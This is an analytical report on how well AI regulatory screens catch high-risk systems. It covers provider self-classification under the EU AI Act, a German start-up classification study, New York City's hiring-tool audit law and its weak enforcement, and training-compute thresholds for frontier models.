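Hanif and colleagues (2023) tested 16 people on a draft of the Act. They classified clear cases correctly 65.6% of the time without help and 71.9% with a decision aid. A difference of six percentage points in such a small group could easily be due to chance. The percentages don't show how many errors put a system in too low a tier. Still, if people get about a third of clear cases wrong, they will probably do worse on borderline ones.

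Schnitzer and colleagues (2026) studied what 78 practitioners found difficult but did not measure their accuracy. In another 2026 project, a benchmark of generated scenarios, recall (sensitivity) for high-risk systems was 88%. A provider with the same recall would miss 12 of every 100 high-risk systems. Real products may be harder to classify, because a company's own description may leave out a key fact that a scenario written for a test can include.

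### The study of German start-ups

The appliedAI Institute for Europe collected 2,451 uses of AI from 628 German start-ups by having a language model search their websites and summarise what they sold. Five language models then classified each use and explained their choice, and the institute kept the most common label. Two human reviewers checked every label and could change it. The reviewers' final answers served as the reference standard.

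The institute gave each start-up the tier of its riskiest product. It also counted a middle tier of systems with only transparency duties, such as chatbots that must tell users they are talking to a machine. The table shows 559 start-ups and leaves out the 69 that the reviewers could not classify.

| Reviewers' final tier | Models' label: high-risk | Models' label: transparency only | Models' label: low-risk | Total |
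|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 0 | 0 | 142 |
| Transparency only | 6 | 140 | 1 | 147 |
| Low-risk | 49 | 2 | 219 | 270 |
| Total | 197 | 142 | 220 | 559 |

The models placed all 142 high-risk companies in the high tier, so their measured sensitivity was 100%. They also placed 55 other companies there, which gives a specificity of 87%. No reading test covered earlier came close to that combination. Chance alone can't explain the result, because a screen with a true sensitivity of 90% would almost never catch all 142. But the method of checking could have hidden some misses.

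### Reviewers who have seen the screen's answer

A reference standard should be independent of the screen. In this study, the two reviewers saw the models' label before choosing their own, and if both accepted it, the study treated it as correct. A reviewer who has just read a plausible explanation of why a product is low-risk may be less likely to notice that it belongs in the high tier. If both reviewers miss this, the study would count the error as a correct classification, and sensitivity would look higher than it is.

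The reviewers changed 58 of the 559 labels, and 57 of those changes moved the company to a lower tier. The other moved a company up from low-risk to transparency duties, so the reviewers never added a company to the high tier. The institute concluded that the models tend to be cautious. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the reviewers questioned higher-tier labels more closely than lower-tier ones.

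The models placed 362 companies outside the high tier. If the reviewers wrongly accepted that label for one in 20, the models missed about 18 high-risk companies and identified 142 of 160, a sensitivity of 89%. If the reviewers were wrong about one in ten, sensitivity would be about 80%. These error rates are hypothetical, and the true rate could be close to zero. To estimate it, the institute could ask new reviewers to classify some of the 362 companies without seeing the models' answers.

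Even independent reviewers could miss a risk if they relied on the same descriptions as the models. The institute warns that the website summaries may be incomplete or simplified for marketing. If a company's website doesn't mention that its office software also ranks job applicants, both the models and the reviewers would lack that information and would agree on the wrong tier.

The developers also rewrote the models' instructions after finding that the models often misclassified certain types of product. If they revised and tested the tool on the same start-ups, the results are probably better than they would be for new companies, just as a reading test is more accurate for the pupils whose scores researchers used to set its cut-off.

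Counting companies instead of products can also hide misses. If a start-up sells two high-risk products and the models identify only one, the company still counts as correctly identified, even though its other product would escape the high-risk duties. The start-ups had about four uses of AI each, so this could have affected the results, but the institute did not report accuracy for individual uses.

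The voting rule could also cause misses. The models chose from several labels, including three kinds of high-risk system, and the tool counted each label separately. If three models chose three different high-risk labels and the other two chose low-risk, low-risk would win with two votes, even though most of the models had classified the product as high-risk. The tool also settled tied votes in favour of the lower tier. A company that used the tool without human reviewers would have nobody to catch these errors.

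### The 69 companies left out

The reviewers excluded 69 companies because the public descriptions lacked an important fact or the law was unclear. One sold battery-monitoring software, which could be high-risk if it performs a safety function in a power network or a regulated product. Another tracked people's movements on video, and the reviewers could not tell whether it also identified them.

A provider can't leave out its own product this way. It must choose a tier, and when in doubt it has a financial reason to choose the lower one. The table shows how the study's figures would change if some of the 69 were high-risk and all of those were placed in the low tier.

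| High-risk companies among the 69 | Sensitivity | High-risk share of all 628 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 22.6% |
| 18 (about the same share as the others) | 89% | 25.5% |
| 35 (about half) | 80% | 28.2% |
| 69 (all) | 67% | 33.6% |

The last row is the worst case for these companies, but it assumes that the reviewers were right about the other 559. If they had also missed 18 high-risk companies among those, sensitivity would fall to 62%. The second row is more plausible than the last, although hard-to-classify companies may be high-risk more often than the rest. Two of the three examples the institute describes could be high-risk.

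### The exemption nobody tested

The institute did not apply the four exemption conditions in Article 6(3) because the Commission had not yet published its guidance. The high-risk share may therefore be too high, since some of the 142 companies could lawfully exempt their products. The sensitivity figure is incomplete because it covers only whether someone can recognise a high-risk use. Providers must also decide whether an exemption applies, which creates another chance to put a dangerous system in the low tier.

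If providers got each of the two decisions right for 90% of high-risk systems, only 81% of those systems would be placed in the high-risk tier. The same loss occurs when a child must fail two reading tests to get help. The 90% figure is illustrative, since no study has measured how often providers wrongly claim the exemption.

The institute expected the 2026 amendments to have little effect on its results because it thought they would change only the dates. The final version also narrowed the definition of a safety component and moved most of the rules for AI in machinery to a separate law. Some products that the reviewers counted as high-risk may therefore no longer be high-risk, or may have to follow different rules. Neither change affects hiring tools, which are covered by the list of uses.

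### Whether a quarter of AI systems are high-risk

In 2021, the Commission estimated that 5–15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The appliedAI Institute for Europe classified each company by its riskiest application and put 25.4% of companies in the high-risk tier. It concluded that the Commission's estimate did not apply to German start-ups, but the two percentages are not directly comparable because they count different things. In the institute's figures, a company with ten low-risk products and one high-risk product counts as one high-risk company, and its low-risk products are not counted.

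If each of the 142 companies had only one high-risk use, about 6% of the 2,451 uses were high-risk, near the bottom of the Commission's range. If all their uses were high-risk, the share would be roughly a quarter. The published figures don't show where the true share falls between these limits. The exemption could lower the share further. Providers would have to exempt the products of 58 of the 142 companies to bring even the institute's company-based figure down to 15%.

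The result is still useful to authorities, because they supervise companies as well as products. If a quarter of the companies they deal with have at least one high-risk system, authorities will need more staff than the 5–15% figure suggests. But the sample includes only start-ups that applied to join the institute's list or were nominated by its partners. The share of companies with a high-risk system may be different among large companies and ordinary businesses that build their own tools.

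### The case for self-classification

Providers know details about their systems that outsiders can't easily find out. The institute's reviewers could not classify 11% of the start-ups from public information, but the battery company presumably knows whether its software performs a safety function. Small differences can decide the tier. A program that plans work shifts from the expected number of customers might be low-risk, while one that uses employees' personal characteristics could easily be high-risk. An authority would have to ask the provider which data the program uses.

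Self-classification also saves time. The institute found 2,451 uses of AI among 628 start-ups in one country. Classifying each one before release would require many specialists at the authority and delay low-risk products, which make up most of the market. Under the current rules, authorities can concentrate on the companies they have most reason to suspect.

The Act places some checks on providers' classification of their own systems. A provider that claims the exemption must give its reasons in advance and register the product, so an authority that later finds a problem can compare those reasons with the facts. Reputable customers may also insist on seeing the assessment. The profiling exception removes the provider's discretion over many products used to evaluate people, including most tools that score job applicants.

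### The case against it

A provider gains by putting its product in the low tier, and it chooses many of the facts that determine the tier. Compliance could be expensive for a start-up. In the German study, the typical company in each tier had raised between €1.4 million and €2.4 million in total. Complying for one product in the first year would cost €216,000 to €319,000, or about 9–22% of that, so even an honest founder could find the argument for the low tier more convincing.

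The customer may not correct the mistake either. An employer that uses a high-risk hiring tool has its own duties under the Act, but these high-risk duties do not apply if the provider successfully claims the exemption. So both sides of the sale save money when the tool stays in the low tier. The European Commission encourages customers to look up such claims in the database but does not say they must. An employer worried about lawsuits might check anyway, but a busy one may accept the provider's word.

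Another weakness of relying on providers' knowledge is that a company can know its product well but misunderstand the law. Hanif and colleagues found that participants often misclassified even clear cases, where they had nothing to gain from the lower tier. The 2026 draft includes many worked examples, which should help, but no study has tested whether people classify systems more accurately after reading it.

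The strongest objection is that an authority can't count or sample the decisions of providers that consider their systems outside the list. The authority could require every provider in certain fields, such as recruitment software, to register and explain its classification, even if the provider considers its system unlisted. This would cost far less than classifying every system itself. The requirement would still miss companies that don't know they are selling recruitment software, but authorities could look for them in advertisements and app stores.

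## New York City's hiring-tool law: employers decide whether it covers them

New York City has relied on self-classification since July 2023, well before the EU's high-risk rules take effect. Its Local Law 144 requires employers to arrange a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools, but each employer decides whether the law covers its own tool. Researchers searched for audits at 391 employers in late 2023 and found 18. State auditors later rechecked 32 companies that the city had reviewed and found at least 17 potential problems, while the city had found one.

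### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that uses AI or statistical modelling to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or similar result about people seeking a job or promotion. It covers early screening as well as the final choice. It doesn't cover software that searches a bank of CVs for people to invite, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job.

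An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor calculates the share of each sex, race and ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest share to get the *impact ratio*. In the city's own example, a tool selects 412 of 797 White applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, which gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.84. American discrimination investigators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can keep using a tool with a low ratio unless another law forbids it.

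The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications the tool will assess. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

### How one phrase sorts employers into two tiers

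The law covers a tool only if the employer uses it "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's 2023 rule limits this phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's result alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. The table applies a literal reading of the rule to five employers that use the same scoring tool.

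| How the employer uses the score | Does the law cover the tool? |
|---|---|
| Rejects everyone who scores below 60 without considering anything else | Yes |
| Counts the score for 40%, an interview for 30% and experience for 30% | Yes |
| Counts the score for 50% and an interview for 50% | No, because the score doesn't outweigh the interview |
| Counts the score for 30%, an interview for 40% and experience for 30% | No |
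| Appoints the highest scorer although the manager preferred someone else | Yes |

The phrase therefore works as a screen that sorts tools into an upper tier, which needs audits and notices, and a lower tier, which needs neither. The employer decides which tier its own tool belongs in, so it can "sort of unilaterally opt out", as the lawyer Reid Skibell told Law360, a legal news service. It does not have to register the tool or file its reasons, whereas an EU provider that claims an exemption must do both.

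A test based on use has some merit, because a score that barely affects the decision can do little harm, and the test gives employers a reason to rely less on software. But recruiters may not follow the weights in their employer's written procedure, and outsiders can't see the procedure or what recruiters do. A recruiter with 300 applications might follow the score almost every time, even if the procedure gives the interview equal weight.

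The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected to a draft of the rule because it gave the phrase a narrower meaning than the law did (CDT, 2022). The final rule still covers a tool only in the three situations.

### The search for audits at 391 employers

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as a job applicant would. The students searched between 24 October and 9 November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. They spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its pages on two job sites, and the researchers checked what they found.

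| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| With no jobs open there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice that met the researchers' understanding of the law.

These rates may not apply to other employers. Most of the sample came from a list of companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. The researchers also added employers whose audits they had found in an earlier search, which probably raised the share with an audit. But the students may have missed some documents that were online. The researchers found two more audits by emailing the employers. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

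### What a missing audit means

Wright and colleagues argue that these figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. They give seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice. The right-hand column below compares each reason with the law's requirements.

| Possible reason | Is the employer within the law? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use an automated hiring tool | Yes |
| It uses one but doesn't know about the law | No, if the law covers the tool |
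| It uses one and has decided that the law doesn't cover it | Only if that decision is right |
| It accepts that the law applies and is waiting for an auditor | No, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to avoid legal trouble | No, if the law covers the tool |
| It has an audit and sends notices by email or post | Yes for the notice, but it must still post the audit |
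| It posted the documents where the students did not find them | Yes, unless the place was too obscure to meet the rule |

They use the term *null compliance* for cases in which an outsider can't tell which reason applies. Nobody knows how many employers use covered tools, so the 14 audits the students found among the 267 employers with city jobs are consistent with very different compliance rates. Suppose all 14 audits were compulsory. The compliance rate would be 100% if only those 14 employers had covered tools, 35% if 40 employers had them, and about 10% if half of the 267 had them.

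Even a posted audit doesn't reliably show that the law covers the tool. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying it believed the law did not apply to its tool. Audits from cautious employers like this one can make compliance among covered employers look better than it is.

Only 26 employers answered the researchers' emails, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three had stopped using automated tools for jobs in the city in order to comply, although it still used them elsewhere. This suggests that the law can change behaviour without producing an audit. The 23 denials are harder to interpret, because an employer that was wrong about the law's coverage would give the same answer as one that was right.

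### Why an employer might keep an audit private

Publishing an audit can be riskier than withholding it. An employer that withheld an audit for a year would face a maximum fine of about $547,500 for doing so, and only if the city detected the violation. A published impact ratio below 0.8 could help rejected applicants or federal officials bring a discrimination case, which might cost the employer far more.

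The published results fit this explanation. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, have ratios below that level. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Another employer posted an audit with two ratios below 0.8 and removed it before the students began their search. That employer may have been hiding a bad result or may have stopped using the tool.

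If employers mostly publish favourable audits, the public record makes hiring tools look fairer than they are. Anyone using these audits to decide whether the law needs a wider scope would be looking mostly at the least worrying cases.

### What state auditors found at the same 32 companies

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. It concluded that enforcement was ineffective.

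The most useful part of the review is a direct comparison. The department had checked 32 companies, and the Comptroller's staff examined the same ones. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, the department identified one case of non-compliance and the auditors identified at least 17 potential ones. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the 17 concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who carried them out, their data and methods, and how companies posted the results. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that offers help with these audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement.)

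If the auditors' findings are the reference standard and include the department's one case, the department caught 1 of 17 problems, or about 6%. That is far below the 59% sensitivity of the weakest kindergarten test in the earlier comparison of reading screens. Researchers seldom get such a figure for AI oversight, because someone has to repeat a regulator's work and count what it missed.

The estimate is rough. The 17 are potential breaches, and nobody has established how many were real. If only half were, the department would still have caught only about one in eight or nine. The sample is also small. Even if the 17 problems were independent, a department that normally caught 29% of problems would catch this few by chance about one time in 40. They may not have been independent, because a single poor audit can break several requirements at once. For the same reason, the problems may have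 come from fewer than 17 of the 32 companies.

Better procedures might have closed much of the gap. DLA Piper reports that the department did not use its own enforcement workbook for these reviews or consult the city's technology office, which had agreed to help it assess hiring tools.

The comparison also leaves out the employers that matter most for under-tiering, which are any that wrongly decided they did not need an audit. The department took its 32 companies from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits, so all of them had in effect placed themselves in the upper tier. The 6% figure therefore measures only how well the department spotted faults in published audits.

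### Complaints as the way to find everyone else

For employers without a posted audit, the department has relied mainly on complaints. Complaints are also a screen, because they determine which employers the department examines more closely. Like teacher referral in Florida, this screen catches only the cases that someone thinks to report.

On its web page about the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, DCWP invites people to report an employer that used a covered tool without an audit or the required notices. Its guidance asks them for the tool's name and type. Applicants usually learn about the tool from the notice, so those who didn't receive one have the best reason to complain but are the least likely to know what to report. To be sure of a breach, they would also have to know how much weight the employer gave the score.

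People who do complain may not reach the department. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 telephone line, which takes complaints for all city agencies. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls about hiring tools were misrouted and never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Timko and Schmidt add that most of the test calls were not recorded as complaints about hiring tools, so the problem would not have shown up in the department's own records.

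These losses multiply, as they do when a child must fail several tests to get help. Suppose one in ten applicants who should have received a notice realises it and calls 311. If a quarter of those calls reach the department, it hears from 2.5% of the people affected. The one-in-ten figure is invented and probably too high, given how few complaints the department received.

Sources disagree about whether the department had to wait for complaints. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave it no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller concluded that the law allows such enforcement and that the department rarely used it. The department's review of the 32 companies supports the Comptroller's view of the law, at least for checks of public documents.

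### The department's reply and the changes in 2026

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak because a complaint line that loses most calls and reviews that miss most potential problems would produce little evidence even if non-compliance were widespread. The Comptroller's findings don't prove widespread non-compliance either, since the auditors did not study a random sample of employers.

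The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, closer review of bias audits and more use of the city's technical experts. It also agreed to check whether employers renew their audits each year. But it refused to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported potential breaches, and it would not commit to investigating all 17 potential breaches.

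The promised changes should therefore help most with employers that have already posted an audit or attracted a complaint. An employer that wrongly decides the law doesn't apply, and whose applicants never find out, would be about as safe from enforcement as before.

Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has since become the department's commissioner, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. In a speech that autumn, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws on AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards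 regulation and protections* (2026). New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes a Connecticut law that draws on New York's and is due to take effect in October 2027. The Connecticut law requires notices but no bias audits, and it applies when a tool's result is a "substantial factor" in a decision. This test may cover more tools than New York's three situations, but employers will still have to judge how much their software influences their recruiters.

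The larger budget weakens the department's main reason for waiting for complaints. It is unclear whether the department has made the changes it promised or reconsidered its refusal to look for employers that failed to post a required audit.

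## Training compute as the screen for AI models

Laws on the most powerful AI models sort them by *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A numerical cut-off leaves less room for argument than New York City's employers have over how much weight a hiring score carries. The EU's AI Act sets its cut-off at 10²⁵ operations, and California and New York State set theirs ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

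Developers can count training operations fairly precisely, but they keep finding ways to get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a fixed cut-off misses a growing number of dangerous models. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of them advanced the frontier of what AI could do.

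### How to count a model's operations

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it learns from text cut into short pieces called tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold.

The developer can check this figure against its hardware. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would together pass 10²⁵ operations after about 29 days and 10²⁶ after about 290.

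Compute appealed to lawmakers partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts, so duties can begin before anyone uses the model. Testers can't measure what a model can do until it is at least partly trained, and the result depends on how hard they try. Compute is also a rough guide to ability, since larger models trained on more text have generally been more capable.

A compute threshold also lets a government act before experts agree on which abilities are dangerous. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains that California's lawmakers risked locking in bad rules if they acted too early and leaving the public exposed if they waited. California responded by requiring developers to publish evidence about their own models, but it first had to decide which developers the requirement would cover.

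Only someone who can see the developer's records can verify how much compute a model took to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, large laboratories usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons. Outsiders' estimates can be far off. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir_Nesov had guessed that one family of Claude models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but after Anthropic's disclosure thought several of them had probably taken less than 10²⁶. Compute laws therefore still rely on developers to classify their own models, although an investigator with the records could settle a dispute about compute much faster than one about a recruiter's judgment.

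### The European line and its two exceptions

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, those powerful enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) presents an exam on the Act for AI legal assistants. Under its marking criteria, a model can enter this tier in either of two ways. The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The second is for the European Commission to designate the model on its own initiative, for instance after its panel of scientific experts raises an alert.

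A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the compute threshold or of learning that it will. With the notification, Article 52 lets the provider argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. For example, a company might show that its training method was inefficient, so its model used 2 × 10²⁵ operations but is weaker than many models below the threshold. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the upper tier.

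When deciding whether to designate a model below the compute threshold, the Commission considers factors such as its size, training data, test results and number of business users. Designation works like a reading screen that flags a child who fails either of two tests. It can catch a model that the compute test missed, but only if someone examines that model.

As with other screens, providers have good reason to challenge a tier that is too high but not one that is too low. A provider whose model falls below the compute threshold does not have to tell the Commission that the model might need closer review.

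### The line in California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 covers "frontier models", those that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The count includes both the initial training run and later training, such as fine-tuning. The law took effect in 2026 (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026).

A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a frontier model. If its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million, it is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties. It must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it finds and reduces major risks (California Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). According to a summary by the California Assembly, the framework applies to the developer's frontier models, and the developer must follow it.

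Lawmakers amended New York's RAISE Act in 2026 to resemble California's law, and the final version has the same training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations and the same revenue test for its main duties. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days unless the danger is immediate. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

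When a dangerous model falls below the compute threshold, how much oversight is lost depends on whether a duty applies to the model or to its developer.

| Duty | What triggers it | What happens if a dangerous model is below the line |
|---|---|---|
| EU: test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft | Each model above 10²⁵, or designated by the Commission | None of these duties applies, though basic documentation duties do |
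| California: publish and follow a safety framework | A large developer with at least one model above 10²⁶ | The developer must still have a framework, but it need not cover this model |
| California: publish a report when releasing a model | Each new model above 10²⁶ | No report |
| California: report critical safety incidents | An incident involving a model above 10²⁶ | No report |

A large company with one model above the compute threshold therefore stays under California's supervision and may choose to apply its framework to everything it makes, but a company whose models all fall below the threshold has no duties under the law, however dangerous those models are. Missing a dangerous model is more serious in the EU, because the upper tier requires the developer to test the model, and those tests might have revealed the danger.

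### What Anthropic disclosed

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude had typically been too high and that better training methods had driven most recent gains in capability, but still considered compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The figures include both the first stage of training and later training, as backslashN notes, so they count roughly the same operations as California's law.

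More than half of the Claude models of 2026 fall below the 10²⁶ line. Counting all of these as misses would be too harsh, because the range includes smaller models built to be cheap and fast. But the frontier-advancing models that Kaplan mentions are the kind lawmakers had in mind. "Most" also leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir_Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models exceed the line. If they do, the company remains a frontier developer under California's law even though many of its models are not frontier models.

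IT之家 reports an example from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who said that a rule based only on a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ had failed to cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A developer with no duty to report such an incident can keep it to itself, and the state then doesn't get the evidence it passed the law to collect.

### How a fixed line loses sensitivity

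The number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls as developers improve their data and training methods. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year, and fewer than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ after about 15 months (log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.29 years).

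The table repeats the calculation with half and double that rate.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Months until it takes less than 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 |
| Twelvefold | 8.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.9 × 10²³ | 11 |

Suppose that ten models have some dangerous ability this year and that each took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's line catches all ten, a sensitivity of 100%. A year later, ten large developers still train such models above the line, but ten smaller developers have each trained a model with the same ability using 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The line now catches 10 of the 20 models, a sensitivity of 50%, although nobody has changed the rule or miscounted. The EU's line still catches all 20, but after about five more months of progress at the same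 rate, the smaller developers could train such models below that line too.

Training a model with 10²⁶ operations produces more ability every year, while a reading benchmark of 70 correct words a minute represents about the same skill every year.

The sixfold rate is a very uncertain average, and one company may be well ahead of another. According to IT之家, Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their figures. Vladimir_Nesov, an outsider, guesses in a comment that new methods that arrived in 2026 brought about a threefold gain.

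Progress may also have sped up since Ho and colleagues made their estimate. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. More compute and better methods both lower loss, so the change does not directly measure efficiency, but it is still a good reason to distrust a rate estimated from older models.

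*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects that AI could help bring about a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027. If that happens, even the last row of the table may be too slow.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds usually argue that compute should serve only as a first screen. Developers release far more models than a regulator can study, and nearly all of them are trained with well under 10²⁵ operations. A threshold excludes those models with almost no effort, and careful tests can then separate the dangerous models from the harmless ones among the few that remain. The EU's procedure follows this logic, since exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption, which the developer can rebut.

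The plan works only if the first stage is lenient, as with two-stage reading screens. In the example above, the 10²⁶ threshold sends 10 of the 20 dangerous models to the second stage. If the closer tests detect 90% of those, the two stages together catch 9 of the 20, and even a perfect second stage would catch only 10. A threshold of 10²⁵ sends all 20 to the closer tests, which catch 18.

So the argument for using training compute as a first filter also supports setting the threshold low and revising it as efficiency keeps improving. It is a weak argument for keeping the threshold at 10²⁶ operations while frontier models are trained with less compute than that.

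### What a lower line would cost

IT之家 reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers' models. McCandlish said this would probably affect Anthropic more than most other companies because its efficient training keeps many Claude models between the two thresholds. A company that asks for stricter rules on itself deserves some credit, but large companies can afford compliance more easily than their smaller rivals.

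David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, warns that the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations could burden small developers to the benefit of rich laboratories. He puts leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times above the threshold (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). Sacks had earlier attacked a draft federal bill by Anthropic that used the same threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Safety advocates also disliked the draft because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised changes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

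Kaplan's disclosure came four days after Sacks gave the 10²⁷ figure, and it weakens the comparison between that figure and the 10²⁵ threshold. Some developers may well train with 10²⁷ operations, but if frontier models can also be trained with fewer than 10²⁶, the threshold is not always a hundred times too low.

The disagreement is partly about what the threshold is for. If a law should cover only the most advanced models, the threshold has to rise as developers buy more chips, and Sacks is right that 10²⁵ will come to include many ordinary companies. But the threshold has to fall as training gets more efficient if the law should cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, so a single number can't serve both aims. The second aim fits safety laws better, because an ability to help someone build a weapon doesn't become harmless when a newer model has it too, though it may become less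 dangerous if defences improve.

How much over-tiering matters also depends on the duties, so a low line is easier to defend when the tier above it starts with light ones. Suppose California lowered its line to 10²⁵ operations and kept its revenue test. A start-up with $20 million in revenue and a model at 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have to publish a report on the model and report serious incidents, but it would not need a full safety framework. Under the EU's rules, the same start-up must test the model and manage its systemic risks unless the Commission accepts a rebuttal.

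### Capability scores and pretraining loss

The most direct replacement for compute would be a measure of what a model can do. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training that rewards the model for good answers. A screen based only on pretraining would have put both models in the same tier.

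A capability cut-off can also become outdated. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, in 2020 GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and by 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score much above 93% by answering correctly. A cut-off of 85% might have singled out the strongest models in 2023, but today it would barely help a regulator judge which of the leading models is more dangerous. Regulators could combine many tests and replace those that become too easy, but they would then have to defend each choice to the companies it affects.

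Capability evaluations may not be good enough. Open Philanthropy, a research funder, warned that they were not on track to fill the role governments and companies expect of them. Developers also run many of these tests on their own models, which brings back the conflict of interest that a simple count of training compute was meant to limit.

Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss instead of compute. Each laboratory would stop at agreed limits until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. Loss reflects better training methods as well as more chips, so it would capture some of the progress that a compute threshold misses. But Kaplan points out that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that Anthropic also warns that a limit on loss would encourage laboratories to get more out of that later stage, which has its own safety problems. California's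 compute count has the advantage of including both stages. Loss is also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI measured it on text from its own codebase, so a regulator would need a shared test.

### Making the developer the trigger

A law can also impose duties on a company regardless of how much compute it used to train each model. The Legislative Analyst's Office describes a proposed California ballot measure that would create a commission to regulate companies by the scale of their AI research. A large developer could not then avoid regulation by training a dangerous model with less compute. The regulator also would not need to know how much compute each model took, which companies prefer to keep secret.

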